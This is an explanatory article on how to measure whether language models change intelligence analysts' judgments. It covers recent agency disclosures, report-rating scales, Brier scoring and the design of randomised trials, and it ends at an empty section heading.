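# Measuring how much language models change intelligence analysis

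## How language models enter intelligence analysis, and what it means to change an outcome

Intelligence analysts turn collected information about foreign governments, armed groups and other subjects into judgments that officials can use. Intelligence agencies now give their analysts language models, computer programs that learn from very large bodies of text and can search, translate, summarise and write. Officials mostly describe the results in terms of speed and numbers of projects. But few studies have measured whether the judgments that reach a president or a general differ from the ones analysts would have reached without the models.

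### From a question to a reviewed report

An official cannot sit in on another government's deliberations or walk around its missile sites. *AI and Expertise*, which a counterintelligence analyst wrote under the pen name Martin, therefore describes intelligence as delegation, in which decision-makers have a service observe for them and interpret what it observes.

Suppose a US defense official asks whether a hostile state will close a shipping strait within three months. The textbook account of how intelligence agencies answer such a question is the intelligence cycle, which has five stages. Managers turn the question into requirements. Collectors gather material such as intercepted calls, an agent's account of a meeting, satellite photographs and local newspapers. Specialists process this material by translating, transcribing and labelling it, but it is still considered raw reporting. An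 analyst reads it alongside what else the agency knows about the state, weighs rival explanations and writes an answer, usually stating how likely the closure is. Colleagues, supervisors and often other agencies review the draft, and the official then receives the reviewed version, which is called finished intelligence.

The analyst's part in this is what Pfaff (2026), in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, calls sensemaking: spotting patterns, choosing between interpretations, deciding how confident to be, and getting colleagues to agree or record their dissent. The evidence rarely settles the question. *The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an article in a CIA journal, describes the usual material as incomplete, ambiguous and often contradictory. Two competent analysts can read the same file and disagree, and nobody can look up the right answer when the report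 goes out. The report also omits much of the reasoning, including the hypotheses the analyst dropped and doubts about particular sources, as The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* points out. Without that reasoning, a reader cannot tell what a model contributed to the judgment.

### Where a model can enter

Language models can help at nearly every stage after collection. Early on, during search and triage, a program ranks incoming reports and the analyst opens the ones near the top. The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It* reports that automated speaker identification and translation at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, cover more than 90 languages, and that analysts read only the relevant fraction of millions of intercepts. The CIA's OSIRIS platform uses language models to summarise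 publicly available material, and analysts can question it through a chatbot. Later, a model can criticise a draft by listing the evidence against its conclusion, write the draft itself, or produce the whole report.

Where a model enters the work affects how easily anyone could later trace what it did. Its influence is much easier to trace in drafting than in triage, because an editor can compare the model's paragraph with the published one. In triage, if the model ranks the one revealing intercept four-thousandth, the analyst never learns that it existed, and the report looks like ordinary human work. Pfaff makes a related argument that generative AI acts before the analysis, by influencing how analysts pose a problem and which options they consider. She also expects analysts under time pressure to accept generated text uncritically. She measures neither effect, and she lists how to audit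 AI's influence among the questions that current policy cannot resolve.

### What agencies disclosed in 2026

Machine-written intelligence was a novelty until recently. Several years before ChatGPT, the US Director of National Intelligence sponsored a public contest for programs that could imitate analytic reports. The best entry looked good but did not make much sense, according to Breaking Defense. *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), by the American policy institute SCSP and its Australian counterpart ASPI, still described analytic managers who banned generative AI or limited it to narrow jobs such as summarising documents.

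On April 9, 2026, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said the agency would place AI "co-workers" inside its analytic platforms, according to Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). They would draft key judgments (the main conclusions at the head of a report), edit for clarity, flag trends and compare drafts against tradecraft standards, the rules by which US agencies judge analytic products. "It won't do the thinking for our analysts," he said. He expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reports that he promised co-workers on all analytic platforms within two years, while other accounts say within the next few years.

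Ellis also disclosed that the CIA had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor describes a report written without human involvement, and The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, relaying Politico, calls it fully autonomous. But the Special Competitive Studies Project, which hosted the event, calls the same report "AI-assisted" in its *AI+Intelligence Summit*. The difference matters for measurement because an autonomous report has no analyst whose judgment the model could have changed. None of these accounts identifies the report's subject, its readers, or who checked it.

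It was probably not the first machine-made product to reach senior American officials. In June 2025 the head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery, said the agency was circulating products that no human had worked on, labelled "machine-generated GEOINT". Breaking Defense's *'No human hands'* adds that the label shows whether a machine analysed the image, distributed the product, or both. The article does not describe these products as made by language models.

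The NSA's plans are less specific. Its cybersecurity chief expects AI to do "much faster" what now takes analysts days or weeks (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*). The agency is also reorganising. It is creating five new organisations, one of them for artificial intelligence, according to a Washington Post report cited in *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is 'probably needed'* (Otto, 2026).

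The numbers in these announcements measure activity. Ellis reported more than 300 AI projects. In a speech on June 30, 2026, printed in the CIA's *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit* (2026), Director John Ratcliffe reported nearly 400 technology acquisitions in six months and a goal of completing most purchases within six months. Buying one system used to take as long as two years before security checks. He said that AI was transforming the agency's work, but he gave no result for the analysis itself, such as fewer errors or better-founded confidence. NGA's *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium* (2025) reports a nearly eightfold rise in key publication rates over three years, but this figure covers the whole agency's output and does not isolate AI's contribution.

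Ellis did claim more than speed. OODA Loop's *CIA is trusting AI to help analyze intel from human spies* quotes Politico's account that the CIA wants AI to make analysis more rigorous as well as quicker, but this is an aim with no figure attached. At the same event, Wayne McCool, a retired CIA executive, named scalability and completeness as the true measure of success. Of the two, only completeness concerns the content of a report, and a complete report can still be wrong. Ellis also said that analysts were experimenting with how to evaluate, validate and cite AI-enabled insights. The Cipher Brief draws four questions from this: how to source such analysis, how much confidence to attach to it, what standards should govern it, and how to tell machine synthesis from human judgment. An agency could answer all four without learning whether AI had changed any of its judgments.

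### From the model's output to the event

Between a model and anything that happens in the world lies a chain:

model output → analyst's judgment → reviewed report → decision → event

An effect at one link can disappear at the next. In the strait example, the model may estimate a 70 percent chance of closure, but the analyst's judgment won't change if the analyst already thought so or never reads the answer. If the analyst does revise the estimate, a reviewer who knows the foreign navy well may change it back. If the revised report gets through, it may reach an official who has already decided to send escorts. And the escorts may not change what the hostile state does.

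This invented example shows how much a model's effect can shrink between an analyst's judgment and an official's decision. Suppose the model shifts the analyst's judgment in 30 of 100 reports. Review reverses 15 of those shifts. Officials read and use 10 of the remaining 15 reports, but in 8 of them the shift is too small to alter what the officials do. That leaves two changed decisions, and perhaps one changed event. A study of analysts' judgments would correctly report an effect in 30 percent of cases, while a study of decisions would correctly report 2 percent.

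Time savings can disappear in the same way. According to an article in The Cipher Brief, an analyst may now get machine-generated correlations in seconds, then wait hours or days for other agencies to coordinate, for someone to validate the sourcing and for managers to approve the product. Another of its articles, *Intelligence at the Speed of Relevance*, identifies the constraint as judgment and connecting insight to a decision in time, rather than collection and analysis. Producing a report faster also gives an official little basis for deciding whether to believe it. A speaker quoted by AFCEA, an association for military and intelligence technology, warned that speed does not necessarily mean success, and asked what happens when agencies with different models reach different conclusions from much the same data. Review would at least expose that disagreement. If every agency used the same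 model, reviewers might share the analyst's error and fail to catch it.

Effects do not always shrink as they pass from estimate to decision to outcome. If an official sends escorts whenever the stated chance of closure passes 40 percent, a rise from 38 to 42 percent changes the decision, while a rise from 50 to 90 does not. A sound warning can even prevent the event it predicts. If the escorts deter the closure, the strait stays open and the warning looks like a false alarm.

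### Four quantities that people confuse

Claims that AI "improves analysis" can refer to any of four quantities, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

The model's skill alone is how accurate its answers are without an analyst. To measure it, researchers give the model the strait question and several hundred like it, wait for events, and score the answers. The improvement in the analyst's work is the gain in accuracy or quality when the same analyst works with the model rather than without it. Researchers call this gain uplift, but "effect" is the safer word when it isn't known whether the model helps or hurts. The shift in the analyst's judgment is how far the conclusion moves, whether toward the truth or away from it. The change in the decision is whether the official acts differently.

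A model's skill, an improvement in an analyst's work, and a shift in the analyst's judgment do not always occur together. A model that edits a report for clarity can improve it without changing the probability it states. A persuasive but mistaken summary shifts the analyst's judgment and makes the work worse. A highly skilled forecasting model has no effect if analysts ignore it. If a report truly had no human author, there is no analyst's work to improve or judgment to shift, so only the model's skill and the official's decision can be studied.

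### The counterfactual and the average treatment effect

Every quantity here except the model's skill alone compares what happened with something that did not happen. That missing half is the counterfactual: what would have become of the same judgment had the analyst not used the model. Statisticians write the comparison with two values for each analyst. Y(1) is the outcome if the analyst has the model, and Y(0) is the outcome for the same analyst, on the same question, without it. The model's effect on that analyst is

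Y(1) − Y(0)

and the average treatment effect is the mean of this difference over a group of analysts. Y can be anything a researcher is able to record, such as a stated probability, a quality score, or a decision coded as 1 or 0.

In the invented example below, Y is the percent probability that an analyst assigns to the state closing the strait, which it does. One model has an excellent record and outputs 90 percent. The other has a bad record but produces equally fluent text, and it outputs 20 percent.

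| Analyst | No model, Y(0) | Accurate model, Y(1) | Effect | Poor model, Y(1) | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avery | 90 | 90 | 0 | 50 | −40 |
| Blake | 85 | 85 | 0 | 85 | 0 |
| Casey | 80 | 80 | 0 | 30 | −50 |
| Mean | 85 | 85 | 0 | 55 | −30 |

The accurate model beats two of the three analysts and ties with the third, but it doesn't change their judgments because all three take its answer as confirmation of what they already thought. The poor model moves the average judgment 30 points in the wrong direction. Ranking the two models by skill would not show which one changed the analysis.

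Each analyst's number now goes to an official who sends escorts if it is above 40 percent. Without a model, all three reports lead to escorts. With the poor model, Avery's 50 and Blake's 85 still do, but Casey's 30 does not. Two judgments moved a long way but only one of the three decisions changed, so the average treatment effect on the decision is minus one third.

A model can also change individual judgments without changing their average. If it moves one analyst's probability estimate from 50 percent to 80 and another's from 50 to 20, the average treatment effect is zero, although both estimates changed by 30 points and one of them got much worse. A researcher who wants to know whether the model changes analysis at all needs the size of the individual shifts as well as their mean.

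No real study could fill in this whole table, because Avery answers the question only once, with a model or without, and the other cells in the row stay empty. A study can still estimate averages. If chance alone determines which analysts get the model, the difference between the two groups' mean outcomes is an unbiased estimate of the average treatment effect. It is harder to determine the model's effect on Avery in particular, which is what matters when someone is accountable for a specific report.

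Ellis's plan would put an AI co-worker on every analytic platform. Y(0) would then be hard to observe, because no analysts would routinely work without one. An agency that wanted the comparison would have to collect unaided judgments before the rollout finishes, or withhold the tool from some analysts afterwards.

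## How the quality and accuracy of analysis are scored

Researchers measuring how a model changes an analyst's work can score that work by having people rate the report, comparing its answer with the one experts give, or checking its answer against what later happens. These scores can differ. A report on whether a hostile state will close a strait might describe its sources carefully and match the view of every specialist on the region, but predict the wrong outcome.

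### The standards and the rating scale

US agencies rate reports against rules that grew out of two failures. After the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, Congress passed a law in 2004 requiring proper tradecraft and an official to check for it. The resulting rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US agencies. Under the directive, analysis must be objective, free of political influence, timely and based on all available sources. It must also meet nine tradecraft standards, which the table applies to the strait report.

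| Tradecraft standard | What the strait report should do |
|---|---|
| Sources | Describe how credible the intercepts and agents are |
| Uncertainty | State how likely closure is, and why the analyst is unsure |
| Information, assumptions and judgments | Keep what the agent said apart from what the analyst concludes |
| Alternatives | Assess other explanations, such as a naval exercise |
| Relevance | Explain what closure would mean for the United States |
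| Argument | Put the main message first and support it logically |
| Change or consistency | Note whether the judgment differs from earlier reports |
| Accuracy | Make the most accurate judgment the information allows, and state it clearly |
| Visual information | Include a map or chart where it helps |

The third standard is the easiest for a summarising program to break. *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) gives the example of a surveillance team watching a suspected spy drive through stop lights and go the wrong way down a one-way street. A model that writes only "The subject drove evasively" has replaced these observations with a judgment. McMahon, a US intelligence analyst, wants AI tools to cite and quote their sources so that an analyst can check each step. He also points out that the directive does not explicitly address the role of technology, so its standards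 contain no separate test for text that a model wrote.

Every agency must evaluate its own products against the standards. ODNI's evaluators do this with a 26-page Rating Scale. The scale was not public when a member of SWARM, a University of Melbourne project on group reasoning, described it in the blog post *The ODNI Rating Scale issues abound* (2019). For most standards, a rater chooses Poor (0), Fair (1), Good (2) or Excellent (3) and adds comments. Two raters assess each report and agree on marks, and a third checks the result.

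Raters label accuracy as Unclear, Conditioned or Unconditioned. These labels describe how clear and unconditional the report's judgment is, and raters can assign them before anyone knows what happened. A high accuracy score on this scale therefore doesn't mean that the judgment came true.

Adding up the marks also means that good maps can make up for terrible logic in a report. The SWARM post discusses weighting the standards, or setting minimum marks for the essential ones, but someone would still have to choose the weights or minimums.

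### Whether raters agree

If two raters give the same report very different marks, a difference between reports written with and without a model may only reflect who marked them. Researchers use the intraclass correlation to measure how closely raters agree. It compares differences between reports with differences between raters, and normally runs from 0 to 1. By a common convention, values below 0.40 are poor and values of 0.60 or higher are good.

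Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman tested the scale in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* (2018), the first such test they knew of. They gave a slightly simplified version to 41 postgraduate students, who had about half an hour to study it and then marked 27 reports on invented intelligence problems. Agreement was poor, at 0.294. In a second experiment, another 36 students first spent 45 minutes marking a practice report in small groups and settling their differences. Agreement rose to 0.612 on the ten reports that had three raters.

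The 95 percent confidence interval runs from below zero to 0.894, so the apparently large gain from a short exercise is uncertain. The design also favoured agreement, because students who had practised together then marked the same report. They may have learned each other's habits rather than a common reading of the scale. Even after training, raters disagreed considerably about sources, accuracy and logic, which are arguably what a reader most needs to trust.

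The same experiments tested whether the scale tracks sound reasoning. The students' marks correlated with expert ratings at 0.293 without the practice session and 0.614 with it. However, the experts were members of the SWARM team, who had also written the reports while testing their own software. The result is encouraging, but it shows only that training brought novices' marks closer to one research group's ratings of its own work, not that the scale identifies good reasoning.

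A larger experiment, reported in *Better Together* (Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues, 2019), gives firmer estimates of agreement between raters. Fifteen raters each marked the same 64 reports. The reliability of a single rater's scores was 0.366. Averaging three raters' scores raised it to 0.608, and averaging all 15 raised it to 0.897. Dropping the standard on visual information raised the figure for three raters to 0.759, almost as much of an improvement as doubling the number of raters.

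These figures affect how large a trial must be. Suppose a model improves reports by half a standard deviation. Noise in the marks multiplies the measured effect by the square root of the reliability, reducing it to about 0.30 standard deviations with one rater and 0.39 with three. A trial with one rater per report would need roughly 1.7 times as many reports as one with three to detect the same improvement.

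Adding more raters doesn't help if the scale rewards the wrong things. In a discussion after the marking, one of the 15 raters said the scale "rewarded just putting headings and separating information". Another described a report that scored highly for its clear message although it didn't address the question. Raters also objected that an analyst who stated a probability without explaining it could get a "Fair", while one who explained it wrongly lost marks. Marks for accuracy correlated only weakly (0.19) with marks on the rest of the scale.

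Language models can produce headings, caveats and lists of alternatives in seconds. So can software that comments on drafts, which IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, set out to develop in its REASON programme. If a trial scored analysis only by ratings, such tools could appear to improve it even if every judgment stayed the same.

Highly rated reports are not known to be more accurate. Marcoci and colleagues did not test that link in their 2018 experiments. They cite a remark by another scholar, Immerman, that a few studies had found a correlation, but they did not have access to those studies. Mandel and Tetlock (2018) argue in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* that the opinions of prestigious insiders took the place of systematic testing, and that some recommended practices may make analysis worse.

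### Gemini and Copilot on the rating scale

With ODNI's support, John Borek, who teaches intelligence analysis at the University of New Hampshire, and Seth Marcotte, a recent graduate, used the scale to assess the output of Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot and compared the results with those of human analysts. According to the University of New Hampshire's *NSIA Scholarship in Action* (2026), the models did poorly at describing the quality of sources, expressing uncertainty, and separating facts from assumptions and judgments. They rated highest on alternatives, relevance and argument. The university's summary does not include the scores, so it does not show how far apart the models and the analysts were.

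Fluent prose may have inflated the high marks, and the pattern of scores fits that explanation. A rater can recognise a clear argument or a list of alternatives from the page alone, but has to know something about a report's sources to judge whether it describes them properly. The university itself groups the models' best results under communication. But if good writing had simply impressed the raters, it should also have raised the marks for sourcing and uncertainty, and it didn't. Models may also be good at thinking of alternatives.

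Raters have mixed views of how well the scale separates reasoning from writing. In the 2019 study by Marcoci and colleagues, eight of the 14 who answered this question called it fairly useful for this, four somewhat useful and two only slightly useful. A direct test would need few resources. An editor could polish the prose of a set of reports without changing the evidence or the argument, and raters could score the original and polished versions without knowing which they had. Any difference in scores would measure the effect of writing style.

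Borek and Marcotte compare only the models' skill. A model that describes sources badly might do a lot of harm to an analyst who pastes in its descriptions but none to one who writes that part herself.

### Agreement with experts

A second way to score analysis is to have specialists work out the answer that will count as correct, then mark everyone against it. A trial in the Bundeswehr, the German armed forces, used an answer key made by experts. This method is quick and works for questions that no later event will settle, such as why a government moved its fleet last month.

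When the experts' agreement defines the correct answers, the scoring cannot detect their mistakes. Suppose they agree that eight documents in a large file are relevant to the strait. An analyst working alone finds seven of them. An analyst with a model finds the same seven, plus two relevant documents that the experts overlooked. Those two are scored as false alarms, so the second analyst's precision, the share of selected documents that count as relevant, is 78 percent, compared with 100 percent for the first. The model would appear to have made the work worse. This will happen more often as models improve.

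Agreement among the experts doesn't remove the problem, since people with the same training can share a mistake. *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* (Lehner, Michelson and Adelman, 2010) collects cases from other professions. Experienced police investigators were confident that they could tell when a suspect was lying, but they did no better than untrained students. In one study, when doctors were 80 percent sure of a pneumonia diagnosis, they were right only about 18 percent of the time.

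Researchers can reduce scoring errors by treating the answer key as a draft. When an analyst's answer differs from the key, new experts can review the evidence without knowing whether the analyst used a model. They have to do this for every group in the trial, because rechecking only the model-assisted answers would give that group a second chance to be marked correct. Errors can also go unnoticed if the experts who wrote the key consulted the same model as the analysts, since an answer may match the key because both repeat the model's mistake.

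### Accuracy against events

For forecasts, researchers can let events decide. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, averaged over all the questions:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, f is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Perfect forecasts score 0, and forecasting 0.5 every time scores 0.25.

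Suppose one analyst gives a 0.7 chance that the strait will close, another gives 0.4, and it closes. The first gets the better score, (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, and the second gets (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36. If the strait had stayed open, the scores would have been 0.49 and 0.16. One event isn't enough to tell who judged better, because the true chance may have been 0.4 and the first analyst may have been lucky. Over many questions, luck tends to even out and the better forecaster gets the better average score.

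Exaggerating confidence worsens an analyst's expected score under this rule. An analyst who believes the chance is 0.7 and reports 0.7 has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting 0.9 to sound decisive gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is worse.

The Brier score rewards both calibration and discrimination. Analysts are well calibrated if events happen about as often as their probabilities imply, so about 70 percent of the events they give a 70 percent chance occur. Discrimination means giving higher probabilities to the events that occur than to those that don't. Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. If four in ten crises turn violent, an analyst who gives every crisis a 40 percent chance of violence is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help officials tell which one to worry about.

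### How accurate human analysts are

Mandel and Irwin's *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (2021) reports that most intelligence organisations do not track the accuracy of their forecasts. An agency that adopts a language model without such records has no baseline for judging whether its accuracy has changed.

*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examines almost seven years of reports by 15 analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa for the Canadian government. The analysts gave numerical probabilities for their forecasts in internal versions of the reports, but the finished reports omitted them. Outside experts then determined what had happened.

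The 1,514 forecasts had a mean Brier score of 0.074, and 94 percent of them were on the right side of 50 percent. Mandel and Barnes split the score into three parts:

0.240 (uncertainty) − 0.182 (discrimination) + 0.016 (calibration error) = 0.074

Someone who knew only how often the events occurred overall, and stated that figure each time, would have scored 0.240. The analysts cut this by about three quarters by telling likely events from unlikely ones. Their main fault was underconfidence. Events they called probable happened more often than their stated probabilities implied, especially on harder questions and those that mattered more to policy. Moving the stated probabilities towards 0 and 1 after the fact cut the typical calibration error from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2.

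This is the best human baseline available, but managers reviewed the forecasts and colleagues often commented on them, so it doesn't show how well an analyst forecasts alone. It would be unfair to compare a model's forecasts with an individual's if only one set had been reviewed.

The Canadian analysts' score of 0.074 is not a pass mark for a model that answers different questions. Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, replied that more than half of the Canadian forecasts scored 0 or 0.01, which suggests that many questions were easy, and that 96 percent of the forecasts looked less than a year ahead. They compare the task to forecasting the weather in Phoenix, where it rarely changes, rather than in St. Louis. If only 5 percent of the events on a list occur, someone with no insight who says 5 percent every time scores 0.0475, which is better than the analysts' 0.074.

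In a follow-up study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), the same researchers found that the headline judgments in reports were as accurate as the rest. They also found that forecasts close to 0 or 1 discriminated less well than more uncertain ones, which counts against the idea that easy questions explain most of the analysts' skill. Their score still cannot be compared with one from another set of questions, so in a trial of a language model, people with and without it need to forecast the same events.

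### Forecasts that are hard to score

Most of the judgments analysts write are never given a Brier score. Of the 3,881 judgments that Mandel and Barnes extracted from the Canadian reports, a quarter explained something rather than predicting it, and 15 percent were conditional, of the form "if X happens, Y is likely". The other 2,315 were unconditional forecasts. About 16 percent of these used words such as "could" or "might", which were too vague to turn into numbers. For a fifth of the rest, it was unclear whether the event had occurred. After a few more exclusions, Mandel and Barnes scored 39 percent of the original judgments. Counting the vague forecasts as 0.5 raised the Brier score only to 0.097, so the missing forecasts probably don't conceal very poor accuracy. In the follow-up study, 1,609 of 3,622 forecasts were too imprecise to use.

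Directive 203 reduces the vagueness by tying words to ranges. "Likely" means 55 to 80 percent, and "roughly even chance" means 45 to 55. But these ranges are coarse for measuring a model's effect. If a model moves an analyst's estimate from 57 percent to 78, the wording in the finished report is "likely" either way, and anyone comparing the published texts will see no effect. A move from 54 to 56, however, changes the wording and looks like a revised judgment. Researchers therefore need the analyst's percentage, recorded before the analyst converts it to a word.

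When a forecast is stated only in words, readers can estimate the probability it implies. Lehner and colleagues took a 2007 US estimate that outside actors were "not likely to be a major driver of violence" in Iraq and asked five people to infer the probability its writers assigned to this forecast. Their answers ranged from 70 to 85 percent. Across ten published or declassified products, the method produced 144 forecasts that experts could check, and the inferred probabilities differed from actual frequencies by about ten percentage points. Of the 34 forecasts rated at 80 percent, 28 came true.

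Establishing what happened was harder in the Iraq case. One expert was certain that outside actors had been a major driver of violence, and another could not answer because the phrase was too vague. Other outcomes are hard to establish because they are secret. The closure of a strait is public, but a cabinet's decision to prepare for it may stay hidden for decades or forever. A study limited to questions whose answers soon become public will favour subjects on which news reports, and models trained on them, are most informative.

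Warnings are also hard to score, because a good one can prevent the event it warns of. The official in the earlier example sends escorts whenever the stated chance of closure is above 40 percent. Without the model, the analyst puts the chance at 40 percent, no escorts sail, the strait closes, and the Brier score is 0.36. With the model, the analyst puts it at 70 percent, the escorts deter the closure, and the Brier score is 0.49. The analyst's score is worse with the model, even though the model helped keep the strait open.

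Lehner and colleagues think analysts overstate the problem of forecasts changing the events they predict. They found no evidence of it in their own data, and they propose having independent judges identify the forecasts that influenced policy, then comparing accuracy with and without those forecasts. That would help, but the judges would have to decide what would have happened without the warning, which is the same kind of counterfactual that makes a language model's effect hard to measure. Researchers running a trial can avoid the problem by withholding the forecasts from officials until the outcomes are known, unless they also want to study officials' decisions.

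### Matching the score to the use

Even an accurate score can measure the wrong thing. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Intelligence Analysis*, a report from the policy research institute RAND Corporation, Ish, Ettinger and Ferris (2021) distinguish four uses of AI: automated analysis, support for collection, support for evaluation, and prioritising information for analysts to read. In their mathematical model of prioritisation, a system's value depends on both its error rates and how people use it. They advise agencies to choose the metric before building the system.

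Which of two programs is better can depend on the number of analysts, which a test of the software alone would not include. In an invented example, 20 of 10,000 intercepts matter. One program flags 100 intercepts, including 10 of the 20, and another flags 2,000, including 19. Neither ranks what it flags. If there are only enough analysts to read 100 intercepts, they will find 10 important ones with the first program and about one with the second. If there are enough to read 2,000, they will find all 19 that the second program flagged. With the first program, they would read the 100 it flagged and 1,900 others at random, and find about 12.

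The Brier score has the same limitation when an official acts on a threshold, such as sending escorts only if the forecast is above 40 percent. Suppose this time that the strait closes whatever the official does, but escorts would protect the merchant ships caught there. If a model moves the analyst's forecast from 50 percent to 90, the Brier score improves by 0.24, but the official would have sent escorts anyway. If the model moves the forecast from 38 percent to 42, the score improves by only 0.048, a fifth as much, but the official now sends escorts, which protect the ships.

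The Brier score also penalizes a missed attack and a false alarm equally when the numerical error is the same, although Tetlock and Mellers point out that underpredicting a big event is usually worse. For this official, a trial should count how often the model moves a forecast across 40 percent in each direction, and weigh the unprotected ships against the wasted voyages.

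## Designing a trial that isolates the model's effect

To learn how a language model changes analysts' judgments, researchers have to compare people who differ only in whether they have the model. A randomised controlled trial does this by assigning access to the model at random. Language models are harder to test this way than drugs, because people in the comparison group can often get one anyway and the model may change during the trial.

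### Drawing lots

Researchers first write down what they want to estimate. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists what a well-defined finding should specify: the people, the task, the access they had, the outcome, the comparator and the period. For the strait question, the finding might read, "Among analysts who cover naval crises, access to the model over three months changed the Brier score by X, compared with ordinary search." Writing this sentence before the trial also stops researchers from trying a dozen outcomes and reporting the one that looks best.

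The researchers then measure each analyst's skill and experience with AI, sort the analysts into similar sets, and randomly split each set between a group that uses the AI and a control group that doesn't. This keeps the two groups comparable. Both groups answer the same questions from the same files. The guidelines recommend giving the controls an identical screen with the AI features switched off, since a better-organised screen could improve the work by itself. The reports are marked by raters who don't know which group wrote them, or the researchers wait and check them against events. The difference between the two groups' mean scores estimates the average treatment effect.

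The three invented analysts from the strait example show why random assignment matters. Without a model, Avery, Blake and Casey put the chance of closure at 90, 85 and 80 percent. With the poor model, their estimates would be 50, 85 and 30 percent, so its true average effect is −30 percentage points. A researcher who gives the model to one of them at random will get one of three results.

| Who gets the poor model | That analyst's estimate | Mean of the other two | Apparent effect |
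|---|---|---|---|
| Avery | 50 | 82.5 | −32.5 |
| Blake | 85 | 85 | 0 |
| Casey | 30 | 87.5 | −57.5 |
| Average of the three draws | | | −30 |

No single draw gives the right answer, and two are far off, but their average is exactly −30. Statisticians call such an estimate unbiased, and a larger trial narrows the spread around that average. If the researcher asks for a volunteer instead, and the volunteer is always someone like Blake, who checks everything anyway, the study will find no effect, even if it is repeated with a thousand such volunteers.

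### Analysts, teams or tasks

Randomly assigning individual analysts to work with or without the model is sound only if one analyst's assignment doesn't affect anyone else's work. In an office where colleagues comment on each other's drafts, one analyst's assignment does affect the others. For example, an analyst with the model might find a rival explanation and mention it at the morning meeting, and analysts without the model might then include it in their reports. This makes the groups more alike, so the trial understates the model's effect. Where analysts work together this closely, researchers should randomly assign whole teams instead.

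Assigning whole teams at random takes more people than assigning individuals, because members of a team share a manager and a subject, so their scores tend to be similar. The standard correction multiplies the number of people by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the size of a team and ρ is the share of the variation in scores that lies between teams. With teams of ten and a ρ of 0.1, the trial needs 1.9 times as many people. If researchers analyse the data as though each person had been assigned individually, the result will look more certain than it is.

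Researchers can also randomize by task, so that an analyst has the model for Monday's question but not for Tuesday's. This produces many comparisons from a few people and suits short questions on unrelated subjects. It works poorly for an analyst who follows one country for years, because on Tuesday the analyst still remembers what they learned using the model on Monday. The analyst may also spend time saved with the model on one task working on another.

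### One condition each, or both

In a parallel-group trial, each analyst works either with the model or without it throughout. In a crossover trial, each analyst does both, in random order. Lasting differences in skill then cancel out because each analyst's two scores are compared with each other. To detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, a parallel-group trial needs about 350 analysts, while a crossover trial needs about 88 if an analyst's scores in the two conditions correlate at 0.5.

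The saving depends on the first condition not affecting performance in the second, and the evidence on that is mixed. In a three-month trial with 133 patent lawyers, the experienced lawyers who had worked with an AI drafting assistant later showed better judgment without it (Nordqvist, 2026, *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*). In a trial with 573 consultants, those who had ChatGPT did better on data-science tasks outside their expertise, but showed no sign afterwards of being better at answering technical questions without it (Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*).

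If the benefit persists, analysts who start with the model carry some of it into their unaided period, and the trial understates the effect. Researchers can check for this by comparing analysts who started with the model to those who started without it. If the results differ by order, researchers can use the first period alone as a parallel-group trial, but it will have too few people. Analysts also can't forecast the same closure twice, so each needs two sets of similar questions, and researchers should randomly choose which set the analyst answers with the model.

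### Controls who use a model anyway

For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running trials of language models, mostly in biosecurity but also in fields such as cybersecurity and medicine. Several worried about control groups secretly using AI. They suggested issuing restricted laptops, blocking websites on the network, keeping the groups apart, and offering an amnesty at the end to participants who admit breaking the rules. Researchers could then exclude those who confess, but this would partly undo the randomization. It is safer to keep them in the analysis and use their answers to measure how much the two groups' AI use differed.

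Participants may also refuse to work without the model. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial of whether AI speeds up experienced programmers. In a second trial, a growing number of programmers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*). Programmers who gain most from AI have the most reason to decline, so the trial probably underestimated the speed-up. According to the blog post *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*, 30 to 50 percent of the programmers also withheld some tasks from the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI.

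METR later tried to get around this problem in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) by giving every participant AI and randomly assigning them either Anthropic's Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Participants had eight hours to make a program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. An intelligence agency whose analysts refuse to give up their AI tools could use the same design, but it would measure only the newer model's effect relative to the older one. If both models distorted a judgment in the same way, the trial would not detect it.

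Even control participants who follow the rules have some technology. Paskov and colleagues describe trials that limited the control group to basic internet search and others that gave it human experts or different software. A model that looks useful compared with basic search may add little for an analyst who already has a good librarian, so the result can't be interpreted unless the researchers state what the control group used.

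### Correcting for who used the model

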